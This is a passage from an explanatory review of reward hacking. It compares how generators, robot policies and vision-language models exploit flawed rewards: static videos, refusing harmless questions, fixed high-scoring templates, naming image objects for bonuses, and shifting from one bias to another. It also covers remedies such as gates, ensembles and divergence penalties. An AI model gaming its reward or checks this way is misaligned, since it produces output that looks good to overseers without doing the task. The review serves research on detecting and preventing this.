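The first line is a gate, a rule that withholds all reward when a required condition fails, whatever the other scores. If a requirement remains unresolved, training should leave the video out. The paper gives these examples, among others:

| Task | Verdict | D | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
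| Move a cloth to the back of a countertop | Mostly complete | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Open a drawer and release its handle | Partial | 0.595 | 0.595 |
| Put a can in a basket, then grasp the handle | Failed, low confidence | 0.081 | 0 |
| Place a green cube | Failed | 0.280 | 0 |
| Move a box to the right | Failed, one requirement unresolved | 0.280 | Excluded |
| Sweep a carton and peel into a dustpan | Complete | 1.000 | 1.000 |

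The cube video has a diagnostic score of 0.280 even though the robot never visibly grasps the cube. It also had the lowest WMReward surprise (0.41), followed by the box video (0.43), while the completed sweep scored 0.46. A reward for predictability alone could therefore favour doing nothing. Li and colleagues avoid this by using WMReward only as evidence and giving no points for it.

In these examples the failures already score below the successes, so training favours the successes with or without the gate. The gate matters more when every video in a group fails. Suppose four failed videos score 0.28, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.08. Without the gate, GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the failures that look better. With the gate, all four score zero, so training reinforces none of them.

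### Testing the gate on failed videos

The researchers tested the gate on 80 clips, of which 57 showed failures, 3 hid the outcome and 20 showed partial or complete progress. The paper's example challenge clips are edited videos. One repeats its first frame throughout, so the robot never acts. In another, every frame from the fourteenth onwards is shrunk to 6 × 4 pixels and enlarged again, which hides whether the robot let go of a garment.

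The correct reward for the first 60 clips is zero. VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex gave all 60 a positive reward. Without the gate, the new system made the same error on 48 clips with one vision-language model and 51 with another. Adding the gate cut these errors to 0 and 3. The 20 clips with progress test whether a reward model gives every clip zero.

This count is too strict for the older rewards, because a continuous score will rarely be exactly zero. A reward model could fail on all 60 clips even if it ranked every failure below every success. The comparison with and without the gate is fairer. It suggests that the vision-language models had recognised nearly all of these failures, or at least the lack of evidence for success, but that the combination rule still gave credit for them. This is good evidence for the fourth design fault.

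It is less informative about training. Li and colleagues did not train policies with and without the gate to compare them, and an edited clip may not resemble the exploits that a policy would find. The reference labels were automatic, and the researchers had already used the clips during development. To measure how reasonable the rewards were, they used a judge from the same family as one of the tested models. They acknowledge most of these limits and call for independent human evaluation and matched training runs.

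### Where did the training gains come from?

Li and colleagues also trained world models with their reward and a new sampler, DynDiff-GRPO, which adds more randomness to the moving parts of a scene. They tested the models on the robotics part of PAI-Bench, a benchmark for physical AI. The domain score, which covers reasoning and whether the actions fit the task, rose from 83.61 to 84.41 for Cosmos-Predict2.5 and from 83.87 to 86.95 for Kairos-3.0-Robot. The October revision also reports gains for a third model.

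The results for Kairos show how much each change may have contributed.

| Version of Kairos-3.0-Robot | Domain score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 83.87 | 80.35 |
| New reward, existing sampler | 84.03 | 80.31 |
| New reward, new sampler | 85.63 | 81.18 |
| Same, trained at higher resolution | 85.60 | 81.42 |
| Same, also generating at higher resolution | 86.95 | 81.88 |

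With Wang and Yu's existing sampler, training on the new reward barely changed either score. Nearly all of the improvement came with the new sampler and the higher resolution. The comparison doesn't fully separate the causes, since the initial model may have run at another resolution and the last two rows also omit a technique for following the prompt more closely. But the table gives little evidence that fixing the reward was enough. A run with an older reward and the new sampler would have helped separate the effect of the reward from that of the sampler.

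In the June version, Qwen3.5 supplied the reward and also judged the benchmark, so an error in its judgement could have raised both scores.

Li and colleagues argue that hacking is fundamentally a design problem, mainly on the evidence that existing rewards misjudge robot videos. That evidence is convincing, but they did not hold a flawed reward fixed and vary the optimisation pressure, so their experiments can't show how much of the damage comes from the pressure.

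### More training against a frozen reward

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, followed Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a general text-to-video model, through longer training on a fixed reward. Their latent reward model scores the generator's compressed, partly noisy representation, so the full video doesn't have to be produced each time. An additional loss, the anchor, kept the generator close to real videos.

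| Training step | Proxy reward | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

This is much clearer evidence that the model hacks the reward by generating videos with barely any motion, because the proxy reward rises as the motion disappears. Subject consistency also rises slightly, probably because a still subject is easier to keep consistent.

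Without the anchor, the videos began to blur around step 15, developed grid-like patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. The training, as well as the reward, therefore affected how fast and how badly the videos deteriorated.

The reward model shares its early layers with the generator, so training the generator can change how the reward model scores a video. However, its average score for real videos barely changed, from 0.551 to 0.540. The paper also lists a fixed-reward result at step 500 with motion at 67.1 and image quality at 60.0, so it is uncertain whether motion or image quality declines first.

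Su and colleagues argue that the core issue is the generator's shift to kinds of video the reward model was not trained on, rather than the reward model's inaccuracy. But before training, the reward model already scored generated videos higher on average than real ones (0.666 against 0.551), so some of the error was there from the start, and training widened the gap.

A reward model can fail under continued optimisation even when it is refitted on the generator's latest videos, which suggests that missing training data is not the whole problem. Su and colleagues tried this refitting without their anchors. At the lower of two learning rates, motion fell from 89.7 at step 300 to 19.4 by step 750. At a rate two and a half times higher, the failure came sooner, with motion down to 16.7 by step 450.

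The full method, CoRe, also stops raising a video's score once it matches the score of a comparable real video, and keeps the generator's internal features close to those of good real videos. At step 600, motion was 86.7 and the average of six quality measures had risen from 81.4 to 84.1, although image quality was still below its initial level. CoRe changes both the reward and the optimisation pressure, so its success does not favour either explanation.

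### Adding motion to the reward

Video editing models exploit the same weakness. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), fine-tuning UniVideo on a standard combination of rewards cut motion by 61% on videos with genuine movement, while the measured match with the text improved. Optimising the model's latent representation reduced motion by 55%. Replacing the reward with one that also scores changes between frames kept motion near its initial level during fine-tuning, which suggests that leaving these changes out of the reward caused much of the loss.

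The researchers compared the rewards with human preferences in 100 trials, some of which used videos with artificially suppressed or altered motion. In those trials, the old motion-quality score matched the human majority's preference only 23% of the time, and the new reward 87%. When both videos were real, however, the new reward matched it only 40% of the time and the old score 50%. The new reward may have learned to detect manipulated motion without getting better at judging ordinary motion.

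The maze judge in *Wan-R1* had nearly the opposite weakness. It gave higher scores to visible, purposeful movement, and the policy learned to produce it. A developer who rewards motion to prevent a video model from generating motionless scenes could therefore end up with movement that looks purposeful but achieves nothing.

### Similar accuracy, better videos

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) changed how a reward model scores good videos relative to each other. Annotators judged one video at a time, marking it pass or fail on physical plausibility, subject deformity and match with the prompt. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time, compared with 55% when choosing between two videos.

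The standard Bradley–Terry loss trains the reward model to score each passing video above a failing one. It does not restrict the gaps between passing videos, so one with some irrelevant feature can get a much higher score than the others. Lian and colleagues therefore added pairs in which both videos pass, with the loss

−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

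An invented group of four videos shows why this could help. Two fail and score 0, and the other two pass and score 4 and 8. GRPO gives the passing videos advantages of 0.30 and 1.51, so training mostly reinforces the one that scored 8. If they had scored 4 and 4.4, their advantages would be 0.90 and 1.09, and training would reinforce both by similar amounts. The benefit depends on having failures in the group, because when all the videos pass, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels any uniform shrinking of the gaps between their scores.

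Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO on several rewards. Human fidelity is a VBench-2.0 score for the realism and consistency of people.

| Reward used in training | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | VideoAlign motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | – | 0.870 | 0.161 |
| SoliReward, standard loss | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
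| SoliReward, with pairs of passes | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| SoliReward, also with pairs of failures | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Adding pairs of passing videos, treated as ties, barely changed accuracy but gave clearly better videos. Treating pairs of failures as ties too removed most of the benefit, perhaps because one failure can be much worse than another. The gain therefore didn't come simply from having more pairs. The method suits criteria where all passes are about equally good, and Lian and colleagues advise against it where passing videos differ meaningfully in quality.

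It is harder to establish whether the improvement reflects less reward hacking. Most of the gain in human fidelity over the standard loss came from the score for keeping a person's identity consistent, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860, while the anatomy score hardly changed. Identity is easier to preserve when people move less, and human fidelity does not measure how much they move. However, VideoAlign's motion quality score, which does account for the amount of movement, also rose.

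Training directly on VideoAlign's motion score raised that score from −0.098 to 0.161, but training on SoliReward raised it to 0.330, so direct training missed much of the possible gain. Similarly weak optimisation, rather than widespread hacking, may explain why rewards hardly rose in Li and colleagues' runs.

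## Which design features make a reward easier to game?

The rewards in the robot, image and video experiments often had several faults at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm each fault did. Other studies vary one design feature at a time, or nearly so. Their remedies all have drawbacks, usually that they need more labels or more computing, or give less guidance early in training.

### Learning a feature that only accompanies success

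A reward model can score nearly every example in its data correctly while relying on a feature that accompanies good behaviour in that data but doesn't make it good. Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of the robot's arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm.

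Each task had a hand-written true reward, which the researchers used to label 52,326 pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used that model to train a policy.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

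The learned rewards gave these poor policies higher scores than the policies trained on the true reward. The poor performance therefore came from flaws in the learned rewards rather than a failure of optimisation.

In the feeding data, nearly all attempts approached the mouth from the front. Along that path, the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions fall together, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

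A reward is easier to game when optimisation can push one of its features far outside the usual range, because even a tiny error in that feature's weight can then dominate the score. In the data for the reaching robot, good states had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight, and the robot folded its arm and spun. For example, a weight of 0.01 adds less than 0.05 to the reward at speeds below 5, but it adds 1 at a speed of 100.

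Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs left in. This didn't help with feeding, because the true reward depends on the position that the reward model misused. Larger reward models didn't reliably lead to better policies either, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments. This is unsurprising for a task like feeding, because a larger network is no more likely to learn the right rule when a wrong one fits the data equally well.

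Simulated rater errors led to worse policies without lowering the reward models' test accuracy much. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to a worse policy than another with 98.5%.

Scratching was the hardest task. The policy still failed after the researchers added data, enlarged the reward model, removed irrelevant inputs and made the labels perfect. Performance rose sharply only when they gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched properly, which required someone to solve much of the problem by hand first.

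Missing information also causes this error. In another feeding experiment, the reward model couldn't observe the food, and the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth while spilling its contents. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could observe everything relevant. A policy that couldn't observe the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward. So only the reward model needed this information, which suggests giving reward models extra sensors during training even if the finished robot won't have them.

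These errors are structural, because more comparisons from the same source would not remove them. Adding attempts that pass behind the patient's head to the training data might fix the feeding reward, just as adding failures on the wrong drawer helped a robot verifier. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage and repeated rounds of feedback, though they explored these only briefly. They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, but performance got worse because the penalty was itself a learned score that the policy could exploit.

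A policy can learn a similar confusion even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from reward hacking because the reward was never too high for a bad outcome.

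### Letting good scores make up for a failure

Developers often score several criteria separately and add the results. The example below uses invented scores for two robot videos. In the first, the robot moves gracefully but never completes the task. In the second, it completes the task, but its movements are clumsy and the video is badly rendered.

| | Failed task | Clumsy success |
|---|---|---|
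| Visual quality | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Smooth motion | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Task completion | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Reward under each rule** | | |
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 60% weight on completion | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Product of the three | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Gate at 0.5, then plain average | 0 | 0.63 |

With a plain average, the failure gets 65% of the maximum reward and scores higher than the success. All three scores are accurate in this example, so better judges of quality, motion or completion would not help. The error comes from the rule for combining the scores, which lets an extra 0.1 in visual quality offset a loss of 0.1 in task completion, however badly the task went.

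Giving completion a heavier weight, w, can sometimes solve the problem. A failure that scores 0.1 on completion and 1 on everything else earns (1 − w) + 0.1w, and a success that scores 0.8 on completion and 0 on everything else earns 0.8w. The success earns more whenever w is above about 0.59. But if the completion scores were 0.4 and 0.6, w would have to exceed about 0.83, leaving little weight for the other criteria.

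A gate doesn't need this adjustment. Its main drawback is that the policy has nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails, because all the rewards are zero. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time and training uses groups of eight attempts, about 92% of groups contain no success. At a 20% success rate, only about 17% do. A gate therefore suits a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

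A gate also makes the whole reward depend on one judgement. If the completion judge wrongly gives the failed video 0.60, the video passes the gate and earns 0.82, much more than the real success. A gate on the wrong condition can reject good behaviour, as it did when Luo and colleagues withheld all reward from any robot that nudged another drawer.

Rescaling the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because two good scores can still outweigh a failure. Liu and colleagues' survey of GRPO describes Multi-GRPO, which calculates a separate advantage for each reward within a group and then adds the weighted advantages. This stops a reward with widely spread scores from dominating the total. But with equal weights, an attempt with advantages of 1, 1 and −1 still gets a positive total.

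The best controlled evidence for gates is still Li and colleagues' test on failed robot videos, which compared scores but not trained policies.

### Rewarding the form of a response

It is much easier to check whether a response has the right format, contains certain words or ends with the right answer than to check how the model got there. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward that skips the harder check can score a lucky guess as highly as a careful derivation.

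Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested several such rewards on vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL family. The main task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. They describe three kinds of hacking, which can occur in the same response:

- **Decision hacking:** the model makes the choice that the reward favours, such as refusing a harmless question.
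- **Evidence hacking:** it mentions objects in the image to collect a bonus, without basing its answer on them.
- **Reward-form hacking:** it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the question.

The simplest reward checked the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Yao and colleagues call it outcome-only, although it didn't check whether the answer was right. The second reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for visual evidence and a penalty for hallucinated details. Yao and colleagues used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the true reward and to estimate the share of responses that were hacks.

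| Model size (parameters) | Structure only | With reference answer | Also with visual keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

At every size, adding the reference answer reduced hacking, but then adding the visual check increased it by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because a model can get the bonus by naming objects. Including a criterion that a policy can easily fake may therefore be worse than leaving it out.

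Larger models hacked less under all three rewards, but the hacking rate understates the remaining damage. With the simplest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than those of the supervised model it started from. With the reference answer, this share fell to 26.4%, and the average response improved slightly.

The researchers also calculated the hacking rate among only those responses whose proxy reward had risen, which they call the newly rewarded failure rate. In several runs it exceeded the overall hacking rate, which shows that gains in reward were concentrated on bad responses. They conclude that training was creating new failures, but the measure doesn't quite show this, because it also counts cases where the earlier response to the same question was already a hack. The comparison with the supervised model is better evidence that training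 did harm.

Ambiguous questions raised the hacking rate by about 3 to 9 points in the reported comparisons. In a separate chart task, rewarding format alone multiplied the average reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1.

Yao and colleagues argue that whether a visual check helps depends on how reliable it is. When they replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge on chart questions, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. This comparison changes both the task and the checker, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. The same model also judged the training responses and the final results, which could hide errors it makes in both. The conclusion is plausible, but a fair test would use both checkers on the same questions and a different judge for the final results.

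They also compared three training algorithms, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, using an extreme reward that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for anything else. Across models of up to 8 billion parameters, hacking rates were 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter one. In the smallest model, GRPO gained reward most slowly and RLOO fastest, so some of GRPO's apparent resistance to hacking may be because it had optimised less by the end of the run.

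The useful remedies here require extra labels or computing, because either someone has to write a reference answer for every training question or the developer has to run a large judge on every response.

### Correcting one bias at a time

Developers can discourage needlessly long answers by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this kind of fix can shift the optimisation towards another bias.

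Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and a public reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
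| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended, and didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test. But the model became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their initial levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

This can happen because hedging takes words. Suppose the reward has a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence. Among the initial policy's answers, both features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their covariance is −0.5 because confident answers tend to be shorter. For normal distributions, the exponential tilt changes the average confidence by

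(covariance × weight on length + variance × weight on confidence) / β

Before the repair, the change in average confidence is (−0.5 + 0.5)/β, which is zero, because the reward for length indirectly encourages hedging and cancels the reward for confidence. If the developer removes the weight on length, average confidence rises by 0.5/β, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed.

The experiment fits this explanation well but doesn't prove that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts.

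Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing the policies trained before and after it:

| True reward | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

They prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every test answer. The proof keeps the test answers and both versions of the reward fixed and varies only the initial policy. In the example above, if length and confidence had zero covariance in the initial policy, confidence would rise by 0.5/β with or without the repair. The reward model's weights are the same whether or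 not that covariance is zero, so a test of the reward model can't distinguish the two cases.

The theorem assumes that the test answers can come from a different source than the initial policy, as they normally do in public benchmarks. It therefore supports testing on the policy's own outputs and does not show that testing is hopeless. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n or a short training run with the repaired reward, starting from at least two different policies, and then measuring true performance along with length, confidence and sycophancy. This takes far more resources than computing a benchmark score, and biases that the developer does not measure can still grow.

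None of the 30 papers they examined on repairing biases reports all of this. In five, true performance fell in at least one setting, though in two of those it fell only in Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported better performance from the optimised policy but didn't track the other biases adequately. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the optimised policy's true performance.

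One of the retested repairs cut the average correlation between reward and length across a whole benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, the four strongest reward models all tended to score shorter answers higher after the repair, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. Since best-of-n and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, the correlation should have been checked within prompts rather than across the whole benchmark.

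Penalising one bias doesn't always strengthen another that is correlated with it. In the training experiment, a length penalty had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy. An increase was plausible because, in a separate study of eight language models, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses siding with a user who was at fault were about 125 characters shorter than other responses.

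### Tiny differences between scores

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking in image generation largely to the way GRPO magnifies tiny score differences, an effect they call illusory advantage. Their method replaces pointwise scores, which rate each image separately, with pairwise comparisons. A judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

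They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with several rewards. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images follow the prompt.

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | ImageReward | Visible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 61.3 | 1.27 | – |
| HPS | 58.8 | 1.34 | Oversaturated colours |
| HPS + CLIP | 61.8 | 1.30 | Some reward hacking remains |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 1.38 | Unnaturally dark images |
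| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 1.44 | Neither of these |

CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. The pairwise method did best on both measures and avoided the obvious faults of the others. But ImageReward is a weak check, because its scores rose even when training on HPS produced garish images that followed their prompts less well.

The proposed explanation is less convincing than the results. According to the paper, win rates help partly because they are more spread out than the original scores. But GRPO divides both scores and win rates by their standard deviation, which cancels out the extra spread. If four images have scores of 0.28, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 and the judge ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Both sets give the same advantages, with 1.34 for the best image.

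Win rates limit outliers. If the best image had scored 0.60 instead of 0.31, its advantage would have been 1.73 with pointwise scores but would have stayed at 1.34 with win rates. The rest of the improvement probably comes from better rankings, because comparing two similar images may be easier for a judge than giving each a precise score.

The main experiment can't confirm this, because it changes the judge along with the format. The pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, while other models gave the pointwise scores. Training on ranks derived from one model's pointwise scores would separate the two effects.

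Pairwise comparison needs many more judgements than pointwise scoring, since eight images require eight scores but form 28 pairs. Win rates also only compare images within a group, so if all eight images become darker, their average win rate is still one half. Pointwise scores have the same limitation once GRPO subtracts the group's mean. If the judge consistently favours dark images, pairwise comparison will reinforce that bias just as reliably.

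### Sharp reward surfaces

A learned reward is sharp around an image if tiny changes to the pixels alter its score a lot. Image classifiers are known for this weakness, since a change too small for people to notice can make them misidentify an object. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* argues that generators exploit reward models in the same way. It measures sharpness as

r(x) − lowest score among images within a small distance ρ of x

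and trains the generator on that lowest nearby score instead of r(x). Suppose one image scores 0.90 but drops to 0.50 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.80 and drops only to 0.78. Ordinary training favours the first image, and training on the flattened reward favours the second.

Searching all nearby images would be impractical, so the method uses the reward's gradient to move the image one small step in the direction that lowers its score fastest. It makes a similar small change to the generator's weights, then updates the generator using the altered image's reward.

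The table shows the results for AlignProp, one of the methods that follow the reward's gradient. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and HPS was the reward.

| Training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| Ordinary reward | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| Flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

With the ordinary reward, HPS rose while PickScore fell, which is a mild sign of hacking, whereas all three scores rose with the flattened reward. Changing only the image raised ImageReward to 0.453, and changing only the weights raised it to 0.511, so either change alone achieves most of the gain.

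HPS, the proxy reward, also rose much further with the flattened reward. If the method only prevented hacking, we would expect HPS to rise less, so much of the benefit seems to come from more effective optimisation. The gains were far smaller for ReFL, which already worked well, with PickScore rising from 21.96 to 22.13.

The paper also reports that sharper rewards correlated with lower PickScore (−0.80) and lower ImageReward (−0.67) during one kind of training. Both correlations come from scores tracked during fine-tuning, so anything else that changed steadily could produce a similar correlation. A 17-person study supports the method, but the paper describes the study as too small for firm conclusions.

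Flattening should help only when high scores are confined to a narrow region. It should not help when a reward model rewards strong colours, because an oversaturated image stays oversaturated after a tiny change to its pixels and will still score highly. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it adds gradient calculations to each training step. The paper leaves extensions to policy-gradient methods for later work.

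### Combining several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same preferences and combine their scores. This group of models is an ensemble. Suppose each model's error has a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and the parts are independent. The variance of the average error from k models is then

variance of the shared part + (variance of a model's own part)/k

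If each reward model's error has a variance of 1 and none of the error is shared, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.2. If half of the variance is shared, averaging five models reduces it only to 0.6, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. Averaging therefore reduces the random errors of individual models but not a bias that comes from the raters or the data.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) measured ensembles against a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had done with single reward models. An ensemble almost always worked better than one model. The paper tested three ways of combining the models' scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, best-of-n still overoptimised the average, but not the lowest score or the penalised score. Reinforcement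 learning overoptimised those two somewhat, and only adding a small KL penalty prevented this completely.

Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models works well because an exploit succeeds only if every model overrates it. If each of three models independently overrates one bad answer in ten, all three overrate only one in a thousand. If a policy can produce a million different bad answers, about a thousand of them would still be exploits. If the models all overrate the same answers, the proportion of bad answers that are exploits stays at one in ten.

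Reward models trained on human preferences often share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation, but some kinds of hacking persisted because every member made similar mistakes. Individual models also had errors of their own, since optimising against one often failed to improve the score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only their fine-tuning differed, but pretraining several models takes much more compute than fine-tuning one model several times.

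*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three output layers, each with its own score, so that most of the computation happened only once. This also reduced overoptimisation, as measured by a gold model. The three scores probably share more errors than scores from separate models would, but a gold-model test is poorly suited to detecting this because its labels contain no human bias.

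Reward models for different criteria can correct errors in each other that copies of one model can't. In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, adding CLIP to HPS reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it. Combining models helps only if at least one of them detects the fault. Neither HPS nor the object detector in Hong and colleagues' test reliably detected distorted images, so averaging the two would probably do little to prevent distortion.

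### How the features compare

| Design feature | How a policy exploits it | Strength of the evidence | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature that only accompanies success | Pushes the feature beyond its usual range | Strong, but only in three simulated robot tasks | Structural |
| Missing or unobserved criterion | Neglects what the reward can't measure | Strong in the feeding task and supported by image training | Structural |
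| Adding scores | Makes up for a failed task with polish | Strong for scoring, weak for training | Structural |
| Rewarding form or outcome | Produces the right format, words or answer without the work | Moderate: four model sizes, but an AI judge in place of the true reward | Structural |
| Correcting one bias | Shifts to a related bias | Moderate: four runs per setting, but one language model | Structural |
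| Pointwise scores with tiny differences | Follows small, unreliable differences | Weak on the cause, because the judge also changed | Mostly estimation |
| Sharp reward surface | Finds small changes that raise the score | Moderate, but mostly measured with other reward models | Mostly estimation |
| Relying on one reward model | Exploits that model's individual errors | Strong against gold models | Estimation, except for errors that all models share |

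## Does it help more to optimise less or to change the reward?

Trying a remedy for reward hacking also tests what causes it. If strong optimisation is the main cause, limiting it should achieve most of the improvement that an accurate reward would have brought. If the main cause is a flawed reward, fixing it should allow training to continue without harm.

The usual way to limit optimisation is a KL penalty, which in Gao and colleagues' experiments did little more than stop training earlier on the same curve. Under some conditions, it gives no protection against reward hacking.

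### High reward at almost no KL

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not how high the proxy reward can go. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this matters when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

For example, suppose the chance that the initial policy produces an output scoring above t is 1/t². Outputs above t then score 2t on average. A new policy behaves like the initial one, except that it produces these outputs with probability 10/t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 20, whatever the value of t.

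| Threshold t | Initial share above t | New share above t | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 100 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If the high scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, because the new policy differs from the old one in at most 1% of its outputs. A stronger penalty doesn't help, because for any β, some threshold makes the KL divergence small enough. With light tails, the divergence doesn't shrink this way. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), the same change would give a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold in the table.

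The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. However, they doubt that real errors are independent.

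Their measurements suggest that the catastrophic case does not occur in ordinary RLHF. When they scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a public reward model, the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Scores for random tokens were harder to classify, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

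Bounding the reward rules out the catastrophic case, so changing the reward is the surest protection against this failure of the KL penalty.

### A penalty with a guarantee

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and initial probabilities, while χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If an output becomes 10,000 times more common, the ratio is 10,000 but its logarithm is only 9.2. This is why the χ² divergence in the table above stays at 100 while the KL divergence falls almost to zero.

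*Correlated Proxies* recommends a χ² penalty on the basis of its definition of reward hacking. A reward qualifies as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the initial policy visits. This excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the negative of the true reward. Hacking occurs when optimising a proxy of this kind leaves the true reward lower than it was under the initial policy. The guarantee is

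true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

with both gains in standard deviations under the initial policy.

The bound follows from writing the proxy reward in standard units as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error. The error has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the initial policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity with variance 1 can rise by at most √χ² when the policy changes. The error can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest is r times the true gain.

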